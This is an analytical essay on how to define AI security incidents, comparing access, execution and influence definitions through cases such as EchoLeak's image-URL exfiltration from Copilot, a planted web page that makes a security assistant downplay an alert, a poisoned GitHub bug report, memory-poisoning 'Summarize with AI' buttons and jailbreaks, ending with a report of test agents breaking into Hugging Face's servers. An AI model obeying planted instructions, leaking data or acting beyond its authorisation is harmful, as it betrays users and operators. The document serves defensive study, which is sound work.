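3. What could leave. The instructions told the model to put sensitive information from its context into the address of an image. The recipient's software then tried to load the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which images could load, but the researchers found a route through a permitted Microsoft service.

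Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and said the flaw had affected no customers. There was no public evidence that anyone had exploited it outside the research.

On the execution view, security fails at the outgoing request in the third step. Copilot was entitled to retrieve the internal material to answer the recipient's question, but not to send it to a stranger. If the software had refused to load the image, no security violation would have occurred, even though the email had already redirected the model. Since the request also discloses the information, an investigator using the access definition would probably choose nearly the same moment. By the influence definition, the incident began earlier, when the model started following the email.

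An earlier attack on Copilot, from 2024, shows how much Microsoft's rating depends on whether the user has to act before data leaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden prompt in a message made Copilot search for private data and conceal it in a link, which the user had to click before the data was sent. Under Microsoft's classification, that click points to a rating of Important, while EchoLeak, which needed no click, points to Critical. The model followed an attacker's instructions in both cases, and the rating doesn't measure how fully it followed them.

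No EchoLeak attack on a customer is known, so under the execution definition there was no known incident. Microsoft had to repair a critical vulnerability, but its customers had no established breach to investigate.

### Why judge actions instead of reasoning

Actions leave better evidence than reasoning does. A system can log a tool call's name, time, inputs and result. An investigator can then compare the call with the policy without reconstructing why the model made it.

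An organisation can also enforce and improve a written policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three advantages: people can explain a decision by citing a rule, check the rules and the monitor against a specification, and tighten the rules without losing earlier protections. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because a model that resists one attack better may still fail against the next. The security argument should also still hold if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

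Like the access definition, this one keeps the number of incidents down. A security team can ignore a planted command that the model disregards, and can count it as a successful defence when the monitor blocks one. The team can still log blocked calls and watch for more of them, as David C recommends, without declaring an incident.

All of this assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the policy is right. In the Claude Code case, the attacker used a command that the approval rules didn't cover.

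### When every credential and tool is valid

The main objection is that a manipulated agent may never exceed its permissions. The recruiter's account is allowed to open applicants' files, and also to send email outside the firm because recruiters often write to outsiders. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that planted text can make an agent misuse an authorised tool while the tool, the account and the infrastructure remain uncompromised. The paper's main example is a security assistant that plays down a serious alert.

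If "compromise of identity" means that someone has stolen or forged a credential, the definition misses the theft of the applicants' files, which would be odd because a stranger now has them.

Some defenders of this view accept that an attack on a model's reasoning may not be a security incident. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, treats a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability issue, even if an attacker exploited the model's reasoning to produce it. This position is consistent, but it makes the number of security incidents depend on how much the firm prohibits. A firm with no rule against sending files to outside recipients could describe the loss of those files as a reliability issue.

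Others reply that a valid login doesn't authorise everything that follows it. By asking for a ranking, the recruiter authorised the assistant to read the CVs but not to email them to a stranger, whatever the recruiter's account could technically do. If each action needs its own authorisation, the email was unauthorised and the execution definition covers the theft.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) shows how a system might enforce this. The system treats everything the model reads or writes as data that can never grant permission. Permission comes only from a signed record of the session, held by the surrounding software. Each action has to fall within a set scope, and the system can also prohibit pairs of actions in the same session. The firm could let the assistant open applicants' files or email outsiders, but not do both for one request. This rule would stop the theft without anyone examining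 the model's reasoning.

It would also stop a recruiter from sending a shortlist to an outside interviewer. *Bounded Agents* assumes that the attacker can't operate across sessions, so its guarantee doesn't cover a memory planted in one session and acted on in another.

### Whether the reply relies on a judgement about influence

A rule about actions can be enforced without judging what influenced the model. A monitor that forbids email to outside addresses applies the same rule whether the idea of sending one came from the recruiter, the candidate or a fault in the model. Where a fixed rule is enough, the execution definition can be applied without considering influence.

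Writing the policy is harder, because it has to express what the recruiter wanted, and people describe tasks to agents loosely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures the user's intentions, and calls this an open research problem. The policy also can't just hold the agent to the original request, because *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents often need new instructions to do their work.

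Suppose the firm does let recruiters send files to outside interviewers, and the assistant issues a tool call to email one applicant's file to an unfamiliar address. The email is authorised if the recruiter requested it, but not if the instruction came from a line in a CV. The tool, the account and the file are the same in both cases, so the monitor can distinguish them only by tracing the instruction to its source. This already requires a judgement about influence, but only about who may authorise an action, not about everything else that may have shaped the model's thinking.

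Engineers can try to automate the judgement with information-flow control, which labels data by source and tracks the labels as the data moves. A monitor could then block any email that text from a candidate might have affected. But according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a language model mixes its inputs, so to be safe the system must assume that every output carries the labels of everything the model read. Soon every output carries every label, and the monitor can no longer use the labels to tell which emails to block. Designers can make exceptions by trusting selected outside text for a stated purpose, but then somebody has to decide which outside influence to allow.

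The approved CV is the hardest case for this reply. The firm deployed the assistant to approve or reject candidates, so approving one is within the assistant's authority. Tracing the source doesn't help, because the CV is supposed to affect the result. A check on the action alone will pass the approval whether it was based on the candidate's experience or on an instruction hidden in her CV. To call the approval a security failure in the second case, the firm has to say that she was entitled to influence the assistant by describing her experience but not by hiding an instruction.

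## The third view: an incident is unauthorised influence over a model's reasoning and behaviour

Under the influence definition, the candidate whose hidden line gets her CV approved has caused an incident, even though she didn't break into any system and the assistant stayed within its permissions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the most detailed account of this view. They write about penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and report how far they got, and they ask what should count as success when the target is an AI system.

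### Resources, behaviour and objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues divide a system that relies on AI into three layers.

- Computational resources include servers, code, credentials, databases, sensors and the files that make up the model.
- AI-governed behaviour is anything the system does that a learned model has materially shaped, such as a summary, a ranking, a recommendation or a tool call. It includes later decisions that depend on the model's output.
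- Operational objectives are the outcomes the organisation deployed the system to achieve, such as admitting only authorised people to a building or spotting dangerous defects in a machine.

Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software as explicit instructions, so an attacker who wants to change it usually has to take control of a resource first, for instance by stealing an administrator's password. A learned model's behaviour also depends on the text and images it processes, so an attacker can change it with a document or a doctored road sign without taking control of any resource.

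Resources still matter in this account. Altering a model's files is an effective way to change its behaviour, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect compromising resources to remain the most important route in many systems. They treat a conventional break-in as one of several kinds of penetration.

### When a wrong answer counts as penetration

They count a system as penetrated if an attacker can realistically make its AI-governed behaviour defeat at least one operational objective. The claim has to rest on an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker, including what she can reach and what she can't. To claim success, a tester therefore needs:

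1. a stated threat model;
2. a path by which that attacker could really influence the system;
3. observable behaviour that the influence produced;
4. an objective that the behaviour violated.

The path has to be one the attacker could use under the threat model. Changing the model's files is a valid path if the threat model assumes that she has broken into the place where the firm stores them, but not if she can only submit a CV through a web form.

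These conditions keep ordinary errors out. Models also go wrong because an input is ambiguous, the training data was thin, or conditions have changed since training. Allahbakhsh and colleagues leave such failures to the people responsible for the model's quality. They distinguish five possible results of a test. Suppose the recruiter's firm has set the objective that its assistant must never approve a candidate who lacks a required licence:

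| Result | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A hidden line in a CV repeatedly gets an unlicensed candidate approved |
| Conditional penetration | The line works only under one configuration of the assistant |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The line makes the assessment more flattering, but the assistant still rejects the candidate |
| Non-security model failure | The assistant approves an unlicensed candidate whose CV contains no planted text |
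| No observed penetration | None of the lines the tester tried had any effect |

### The security assistant that plays down an alert

The paper's main example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up outside reports on known threats, recommends a severity level for each alert and can start a prepared response. Destructive actions need a person's approval. The objective is that no high-severity alert is downgraded, closed or left out without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

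The attacker has no login, can't see the assistant's instructions and can't alter the model. But attackers supply much of what a security team reads, because the record of an attempted intrusion contains the intruder's own filenames, commands and web addresses. She can use this to put text in front of the assistant:

1. She registers a domain and puts up a page that looks like a software-update notice. Text on the page tells automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives.
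2. Her intrusion attempt involves that domain, and the monitoring software raises a high-severity alert.
3. While assessing the alert, the assistant looks up the domain, and the page enters its context.
4. The model takes the text as an instruction. It leaves signs of the intrusion out of its summary and recommends closing the alert.
5. The analyst reads the summary and turns to something else, which gives the intruder more time.

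The assistant has failed at the job the security team gave it, even though nobody has broken into the team's accounts, its servers or the model.

A monitor of the kind that supporters of the execution definition recommend could stop the assistant from closing a serious alert without an analyst's confirmation. However, an analyst who relies on a misleading summary may confirm the closure herself, and the monitor would then allow it as a properly authorised action. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as an indirect violation, because the assistant has shaped a person's decision in a way that defeats its own purpose. They regard human approval as a weak safeguard when the assistant's output is the person's main source of information.

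To test for this weakness, they would first run the alert without the planted page and check that the assistant rates it correctly. They would then add the page and repeat the run many times, recording the model version, settings, retrieved text and result. The paper reports no such trials. The example shows how to apply the definition, but not how often the attack would work.

A defender of the access definition could also reply that the incident is the attempted break-in that raised the alert, and that the assistant's bad advice is only the reason the team missed it. But a team that dealt only with the break-in would leave the assistant open to the next planted page. The reply also doesn't work for one of the paper's shorter examples, in which a manipulated image makes an automated inspection system overlook a critical fault, because that case involves no intrusion.

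### From penetration to incident

A penetration test establishes what an attacker could do, while an incident has already happened to a system in use, so some of the definition doesn't carry over to incidents. An investigator has to find out whether influence occurred and where it came from, rather than show that it was feasible, and she may have only one bad output to work with.

The link from influence to behaviour to a violated objective does carry over. Allahbakhsh and colleagues briefly make this link when they recommend that incident-response teams treat an objective violation as a "security event" if it arises from adversarial influence. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an event is only a sign of a possible breach, so this is slightly weaker than calling the violation an incident. They may not have intended that distinction, though, and a team that had confirmed such a violation would have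 little reason to merely log it.

Under the definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, an incident can begin later than under one that requires only steering. In the theft of the applicants' files, an outsider is already steering the assistant when its plan changes, but this is only a susceptibility until the assistant violates an objective, perhaps by sending the files. A firm needs to count the steering itself if it wants to intervene before any damage, but has reason to wait for the violated objective if it wants fewer incidents, each with a clear account of what went wrong.

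### Other writers who locate the incident in behaviour

Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes close to defining an incident as influence. It discusses AI incidents that need not involve malware, a stolen credential or an intrusion. If an attacker talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's data, for example, the network records an ordinary successful request. The Alliance concludes that the incident "materializes at the application and semantic layer", meaning in the words and how the model interprets them. But this example ends with a loss of confidentiality, which the access definition already covers, so it supports looking for incidents at that layer more than it supports a new definition.

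The Coalition for Secure AI, a group that writes open guidance on securing AI, goes further. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking as types of AI security incident. It describes prompt injection as manipulating inputs to bypass safeguards "or alter system behavior", so a change in behaviour is enough. In another entry, someone puts tape over a speed-limit sign so that a car's autopilot misreads it, although the attacker never touches the car. However, the framework's executive summary groups crafted inputs that get past a filter with models whose accuracy declines as their data changes, under performance and robustness failures rather than security.

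The law firm Jeffer Mangels (2026) uses similar language. It distinguishes conventional data breaches from "AI-native breaches", which include the manipulation of a model's behaviour. OWASP, the foundation behind the AI Exchange, lists agent goal hijack among the leading risks for AI agents. This category covers attacks that redirect what an agent is trying to do, which is close to the influence definition. But a list of risks doesn't need to specify when a risk becomes an incident.

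Pustozerova and colleagues explain why this definition is especially attractive for agents. An attack on an older AI system might consist of one input and one output, but an attack on an agent can unfold over many steps, and prompts and data that look harmless can lead to harm through the agent's own reasoning. The paper nevertheless keeps the older ISO/IEC definition of an attack.

### A real case: poisoned recommendations

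In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Companies had added hidden instructions to that request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that saved such an instruction could favour the company in later conversations.

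Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its researchers describe the prompts as attempts to plant commands in memory, so these figures don't show how many users received skewed advice. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* makes the stronger claim that the prompts permanently skew recommendations. The OECD's automated incident monitor also lists the case, under the title *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). The entry, which isn't the OECD's official view, says the manipulation causes indirect harm by making the assistants' outputs worse and less trustworthy. It also puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently by confusing companies with prompts.

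The user clicked the button, the request went through the user's own account, and the assistant's memory worked as designed, so none of this required a breach. The companies also didn't have to steal anything to benefit.

The case is weaker evidence that the influence definition is needed, because the execution definition can also cover it by treating the unauthorised save to memory as the incident. The definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues might not apply until later, when the assistant first gives the user a biased recommendation. But a company could leave out the instruction to remember and slant only the summary on the screen. The execution definition would then not apply, because the assistant would have saved nothing and misused no tool, even though the company had secretly influenced what the user read.

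### The Warner bills

Two US Senate bills include manipulation in their definitions of an "artificial intelligence security incident". Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed when that Congress ended. Warner introduced the second, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), in July 2026. Under both bills, NIST would set up a public database of incidents, with voluntary reporting.

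Each definition covers events that make it easier to extract information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, and events that make it easier to manipulate the system "in order to subvert" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. Warner's new bill changes the wording as follows.

| Element | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the event | "increases" the risk of extraction or the ability to manipulate | "materially increases" either one |
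| Extraction | By a third party | "unauthorized", and by an unauthorised party |
| Who might manipulate the system | "a third party" | Not specified |
| Purpose of the manipulation | To subvert one of the three properties | The same |

The word "increases" makes both definitions broad. Benesch's *New AI Security Bill Introduced to Improve Tracking and Processing* (2024), a law firm's note on the earlier bill, observes that no actual harm or unauthorised activity has to occur. Under the 2024 text, NIST would have decided whether an incident posed a "material" enough risk to enter the database. The 2026 text puts materiality into the definition and would give NIST 180 days after enactment to publish non-binding criteria and examples.

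The extraction clause now requires the extraction to be unauthorised, which excludes events that merely help customers understand the product. Read literally, the 2024 wording could have covered such events, because anyone who uses a chatbot learns something about its behaviour. Removing "third party" widens the manipulation clause, which can now cover an event that makes it easier for an employee to manipulate the system.

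Neither bill requires access, so planting text for a model to read could be enough. But the manipulation must target one of the three properties, so whether the approved CV qualifies depends on whether integrity covers a system's answers, as it does under the access definition.

The clause also refers to the ability to manipulate a system rather than to the manipulation itself. A faulty update that disables a filter makes manipulation easier, so it could count as an incident before anyone tries to exploit it. A candidate who hides a line in her CV uses an existing weakness, so on a literal reading she may not have increased anyone's ability to manipulate the system. Read this way, the clause fits the discovery of a new vulnerability better than the use of an old one. NIST would probably read it more broadly, since an incident database that left out attacks would be of little use.

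The 2026 bill's separate definition of a vulnerability offers some support for a broad reading of integrity. Its list of techniques for subverting the three properties includes attacks designed to circumvent or degrade a system's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", which the 2024 list did not. The addition suggests that getting a model to abandon its safety training can itself subvert one of the properties. However, the vulnerability definition still requires a third party and a lack of authorisation, neither of which is required by the manipulation clause in the incident definition.

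### Japan's rule: the route matters more than the loss

*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, starts with types of attack rather than with access. It catalogues twelve, including those that interfere with a model's training or operation and those that exploit or tamper with its inputs or outputs.

This rule leaves out the theft of a model by an intruder who exploits a flaw in a network device, because she doesn't interfere with how the model works or with its inputs and outputs. The rule does cover the attack if she sends the model a great many queries and uses the answers to copy it. Under the access definition, the owner loses confidentiality in both cases.

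The institute assumes that organisations already take conventional security measures, and it wrote the catalogue to cover what those measures might miss. It isn't suggesting that the theft is unimportant, and the catalogue doesn't define an incident. But if a firm used the rule to decide which incidents belong to its AI security team, that team would not be responsible for the theft of the firm's most valuable model.

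The catalogue also suggests that attacks by influence can violate the three traditional properties. AISI Japan classifies a malfunctioning model and a bypassed safeguard as losses of integrity. It classifies one form of prompt injection, in which planted reference text makes a model refuse legitimate requests, as a loss of availability. Many attacks that work only by influence therefore fit the access definition, if its supporters accept the broader reading of integrity.

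### Damage without a breach

An attacker who can steer a model may never need to break into anything. She has what she wanted once the analyst closes the alert or the inspector passes the faulty machine. A security team that waits for a stolen credential or an improper tool call may investigate too late or not at all. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that the danger grows with the model's authority. A bad answer from a chatbot may do little harm, but the same model can do much more harm when a hospital or a security team acts on its recommendations.

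It is less clear how often this happens. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 finding that attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks on models. At that time, defining incidents by influence would have added few real ones. But the companies in Microsoft's report needed only a button on their own websites, so influencing a model isn't always more expensive.

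### Does every bad output become an incident?

The obvious objection is that models often produce bad outputs, and nearly every output reflects somebody's influence. If steering a model counts as an incident, a security team could have to investigate every poor summary.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues anticipate this and reply with their conditions. A hallucinated sentence doesn't count as an incident, and neither does a severity rating that an analyst disagrees with. In the security example, a mistaken summary counts only if the attacker induced it and it contributed to a failure to escalate the alert. They also reject "the model was fooled" as a report on its own, because it doesn't identify the attacker's path or the objective that failed.

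This reply works well in a test, where the tester controls the planted text and can compare results with and without it. Showing what caused a single output in a live system is harder, especially when the model often makes mistakes without interference. Suppose an assistant wrongly downgrades 2% of serious alerts without interference and 30% when a planted page is in its context. If the page never prevents an error that would have happened anyway, it accounts for 28 of every 30 wrong downgrades, and an investigator who finds the page in the assistant's context after one of these errors can be fairly confident of the cause. If the rates were 20% and 25%, the page would account for only one wrong downgrade in five.

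The conditions also depend on having a clear objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want organisations to set objectives before testing and reject vague ones such as "the assistant should be trustworthy". They acknowledge that writing good objectives is an unsolved problem, partly because it involves judgements about what is acceptable. A firm without a written objective could choose one after the event. It might, for example, avoid declaring an incident by saying that the assistant was only ever meant to offer suggestions. The execution definition has a similar weakness, because a firm can reduce its incident count by prohibiting less.

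This definition has the same problem with ordinary persuasion as the broad reading of integrity does. If a candidate lies about having the required licence and the assistant approves her, all four conditions can hold. Under the definition, her lie is then no different from a hidden instruction. Allahbakhsh and colleagues draw the necessary distinction in the security example, where the assistant goes wrong by treating the web page as an instruction rather than as evidence, but they don't include that distinction in their definition.

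## When influence on a model is unauthorised

Everything in a model's context influences its output, and most of that influence is harmless or wanted. The influence definition therefore needs a test for when influence is unauthorised. The test could use the rank of the source, the provenance of the data that caused an action, the intent of the user or operator, or the violation of a stated objective. All four tests classify obvious attacks as unauthorised, but they give different results in more ordinary cases.

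### One assistant, five inputs

Suppose a company gives its buyers an assistant that reads their email, searches the web, drafts replies and forwards messages. The company is the operator and each buyer is a user. The company has told the assistant to write formally. It has also set two objectives: the assistant must not send company information to outsiders without a buyer's approval, and it must rank suppliers on price, quality and delivery record. The assistant goes along with each of these inputs:

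1. A buyer tells it to drop the formal style and write a chatty reply to an old contact.
2. A buyer jailbreaks it. He presents his request as a scene from a novel and gets a usable phishing message, which the model's provider forbids.
3. A supplier's email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send back the quotes from rival suppliers.
4. A supplier's email openly asks the reader to forward the attached invoice to the accounts department.
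5. A supplier writes its product page so that AI assistants will recommend it. The page contains no orders, but it answers the questions buyers usually ask and compares the product favourably with its rivals.

### The rank of the source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text, and the higher rank wins any conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a detailed one. In the October 2025 edition, the order is:

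1. root rules, which nobody can override;
2. system rules and messages from OpenAI;
3. instructions from developers, who build products on the model;
4. instructions from users;
5. guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.

Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority.

The model is supposed to collect every instruction from the spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the rank of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, that a later message of the same rank replaces, or that looks like a mistake. It should ignore instructions from anywhere else, such as a web page, unless someone with authority has delegated it to that source, as a buyer does by saying "follow the steps on our IT page".

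In the example, the company has the developer's rank, so its style rule outranks the buyer's request and the chatty reply is unauthorised. In a similar case from OpenAI, a student tells an AI maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and the tutor should keep giving hints. Hardly anyone would call it a security incident if the tutor gave in, so a breach of rank can't be enough by itself to make something an incident.

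The jailbreak is also unauthorised, because the provider's rules take priority over the buyer's instructions. Neither email has any authority, although the buyer could have given them some by asking the assistant to deal with incoming invoices. The product page's influence is not unauthorised, because this order of priority applies to instructions and the page contains only information.

A job candidate who lies about having a licence may be committing fraud, but her lie isn't unauthorised influence in this sense, because the assistant was supposed to weigh the information she gave. If she hid an order to the assistant, that would be unauthorised, because she would be claiming an authority she doesn't have.

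The wording of a sentence doesn't always show whether it is information or an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a web page with text saying that the user wants the assistant to fetch private data and email it to a stranger. That is grammatically a statement of fact, so the rule has to be that outside text never counts as evidence of what the assistant may do. A supplier can tell the assistant what a product weighs, but can't establish that the company has approved the purchase just by saying so.

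Models don't reliably follow such rankings, which is a serious problem for anyone using them as a defence. The unreliability matters less for a definition, because a rule can define what counts as a breach even if models often break it.

A bigger problem for the definition is that text takes its rank from the message it arrives in, even if someone else wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity without noticing that its last line tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The line is unquoted text in a user message, so by rank alone it has the user's authority. In another example, the user delegates authority to a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. OpenAI wants the model to ask for confirmation in both cases, because it is unclear where the instructions came from.

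### The provenance of the data

Under a provenance test, an investigator identifies the data that caused an action, finds out who wrote it, and asks whether that person was authorised to cause such an action. For the pasted article, that person is the author of the final line, regardless of who pasted the article.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers planted instructions in a bug report on a public software project. Using a demonstration account that owned the project, they then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the owner's private projects, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, and published it where anyone could read it. The request was harmless, the credentials were the owner's, and the researchers found no flaw in the code of the tool that connected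 the agent to GitHub. The publication was unauthorised because the instructions that led to it came from a stranger's bug report.

Tracing is difficult because a model mixes its inputs, so engineers often use substitutes. Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent open only one project per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an owner from comparing two projects. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a coding agent that accepts data only after a filter has checked who wrote it, and human reviewers release anything the filter blocks by mistake.

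The simplest provenance rule is that an outsider's text may not cause an action. The style request and the jailbreak pass, since a buyer wrote them. The hidden line and the open request about the invoice fail, because a supplier's words led the assistant to send something. The product page fails too, but so would every other supplier's page, and there would be no point in searching the web if outside text could never affect a recommendation.

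### What the user or operator intended

A valid login doesn't show what the user or operator wanted, so OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

In the email assistant example, the buyer wanted both the chatty reply and the phishing message, while the company wanted neither. An intent test can't settle whether the influence was unauthorised until someone ranks one party's intent above the other's.

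The test works better for the emails. Neither the buyer nor the company wanted rivals' quotes sent to a supplier, and both presumably want invoices to reach the accounts department. But people seldom form an intention about every possible influence. The buyer wants a good supplier and has probably never considered how much a supplier may flatter its product on its page. If the recommendation turns out badly, he may sincerely say he never wanted the assistant influenced like that, though he might not have objected if the product had been good.

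### Whether a stated objective failed

Under the objective test, the hidden line causes a violation once the quotes leave the company. If a filter stops the message, there is no violation. The chatty reply, the jailbreak and the forwarded invoice violate neither of the company's objectives.

This test is the most useful one for the product page. If the page moves a worse supplier to the top of the list, the assistant has failed to rank suppliers on the company's criteria. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give a similar example, in which attackers coordinate their inputs to shift a system's recommendations and distort users' decisions. But a lie about prices would also violate the objective, as the candidate's lie about her licence did, so the test can't show that anyone exceeded their authority.

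### Where the verdicts part

| Input | Rank of the source | Provenance of the data | Intent of user or operator | Stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer overrides the style rule | Unauthorised, unless the company lets buyers choose | Authorised | Buyer wanted it, company didn't | No violation |
| Buyer jailbreaks the assistant | Unauthorised | Authorised | Buyer wanted it, company didn't | No violation |
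| Email hides an instruction | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Violation once the quotes leave |
| Email openly asks for an invoice to go to accounts | Unauthorised, unless someone delegated authority | Unauthorised under the simplest rule | Probably authorised | No violation |
| Supplier writes a page to win recommendations | Authorised as information | Unauthorised under the simplest rule, like every outside page | Unclear | Violation if a worse supplier comes first |

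The hidden instruction is the only case where every test gives the same result, and the objective test gives that result only if the quotes leak. Someone who checks a definition only against attacks like this one won't notice that the choice of test matters.

An influence can be unauthorised even when it is not concealed. Willison gives the example of an email that tells his assistant that Willison approved the request, then asks it to forward his password-reset messages and delete the originals. Nothing in the email is hidden, but following it could let a stranger take over his accounts. Concealment is still good evidence that the sender expected a refusal.

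A supplier can already email its own invoice to the accounts department, but it can't read someone else's password resets, so a sender gains more from the resets than from the invoice. This fits the rule from Willison's discussion with Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The fit is imperfect because an invoice forwarded from a buyer's account may look approved by the buyer, which would help someone sending a fake one. The company could allow the forwarding and have the assistant mark the invoice as unchecked.

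It could instead require the buyer to confirm every forward, but people stop reading confirmations when they see too many. OpenAI warns that asking users to approve trivial actions can train them to approve everything, and Invariant Labs reports that many users already set their agents to "Always Allow".

### When the user is the danger

Suppose a buyer tells the assistant to forward every supplier contract to his personal address because he is about to join a competitor. The request comes from a genuine user, and nobody has tricked the assistant. It is consistent with the objective about company information, which allows disclosure with a buyer's approval. It also passes the rank test, unless the company has a higher-ranking rule against it. The company's own intent is the only obvious ground for objecting.

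Pustozerova and colleagues write that when an agent faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, this "may or may not constitute a security incident", depending on the threat model. If the company's threat model includes only outsiders, the buyer has misused a tool that worked as intended. If it includes dishonest staff, the same request is an attack.

In all three sources cited for this point, the attacker is an outsider whose text reaches the agent. Willison warns against giving an agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally together, because an attacker who controls the content can then steal the data. Invariant Labs assumes that the user's request is harmless. Meta lists almost the same three ingredients and advises developers to allow an unsupervised agent only two of them in a session. In one of its examples,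 a travel assistant open to the public, Meta counts what the assistant finds on the web as untrusted input, but not the requests that members of the public type.

All the examples in the three sources are therefore threat models that leave out the dishonest buyer, so they support only part of the claim. The rest follows from the definition of a threat model, which has to specify who might attack.

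Even these sources differ in what they count, because they use different threat models. Willison later acknowledged that his three ingredients cover only data theft. Meta also includes agents that can change the state of a system, so a planted instruction to delete files falls within its model but outside Willison's. Meta does not claim that its rule protects against misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers a less serious result of prompt injection. An operator who used either model as its test for incidents would not count a skewed supplier ranking as one.

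### Safety, security and the status of jailbreaks

We can also classify these cases by the intent of whoever causes the harm, which is separate from what the user or operator wanted the assistant to do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

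They explain the difference with a message that changes on its way from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line caused the change, Bob can usually detect it with a checksum, a number that Alice computes from the message and Bob computes again. A forger could recompute the checksum to match the altered message, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two cases need different defences even though the altered message may be identical.

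Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaking as a security issue when attackers use it to bypass safety filters and deliberately misuse a model, and toxic answers that result from poor training as a safety issue. This division is workable for research but harder to apply to a single conversation. A novelist who wants a realistic phishing message for a chapter and a fraudster posing as one could type the same words and get the same reply. The first case would be a safety failure and the second a security failure, but the transcript wouldn't show which had occurred, and the provider would probably make the same fix either way.

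Pustozerova and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by who needs protection. Safety protects outsiders from the AI system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. A jailbreak used to write phishing messages fits both descriptions, because the user defeats the system's safeguards and other people receive the messages. OpenAI uses the same risk category for an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files, and for one that obeys a website's hidden instructions, because both pursue the wrong goal.

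Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, reserves it for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and treats jailbreaking as a different issue. He separates the two because developers who confuse them may ignore prompt injection, thinking an embarrassing answer is the model provider's problem. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" more loosely. Their main example is an attacker forcing a model past its own safety filters, which Willison would call a jailbreak.

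Rank is a more usable test of authorisation than the attacker's intent. A jailbreak is unauthorised in relation to the provider because it gets the model to break the provider's rules, whatever the user's motive. The provider can judge its severity by what the user obtained. A jailbreak isn't automatically an incident for the company that deployed the assistant, but it is one if it exposes data, gives the user access to a tool they shouldn't have, or breaks the company's own rules.

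### What an operator has to write down

Rank and provenance work best together. Provenance identifies who wrote the text that caused an action, and a written ranking defines what that author may make the model do. Whether the influence was unauthorised then doesn't depend on the attacker's motive or the outcome, and two investigators with the same records should usually agree. A test based on intent is less consistent because someone has to reconstruct the intent afterwards, and it still needs a ranking when the user and the operator disagree. Stated objectives help investigators judge how serious an unauthorised influence was and catch skewed recommendations that involve no instruction.

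None of this works if the operator makes the decisions after the event. The company with the email assistant would need to record:

- which of its rules buyers may override, so that a chatty reply isn't a breach;
- which actions an outsider's text may trigger without approval, such as forwarding the sender's own invoice to accounts;
- which sources have delegated authority, and who is allowed to edit them;
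- the criteria for recommendations, in enough detail to show that a ranking departs from them;
- whether its threat model includes its own staff.

OpenAI proposes something similar for individual tasks. The user and the assistant agree on a scope of autonomy, which the system records as the permitted tools, the limits on each tool, the maximum cost and the time by which the assistant must stop. The suggested record has no separate field for whose text may trigger an action. An operator who wanted to use the record to judge whether influence was authorised would have to add that field or put the rule in the free-text field for additional details.

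## Whether a security incident needs an outside attacker

The tests for unauthorised influence all depend on whose words steered a model. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems, although no outsider is known to have steered them. Those organisations clearly suffered security incidents. What happened to the companies that built the agents is harder to classify, because nobody had attacked their models.

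### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the platform's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

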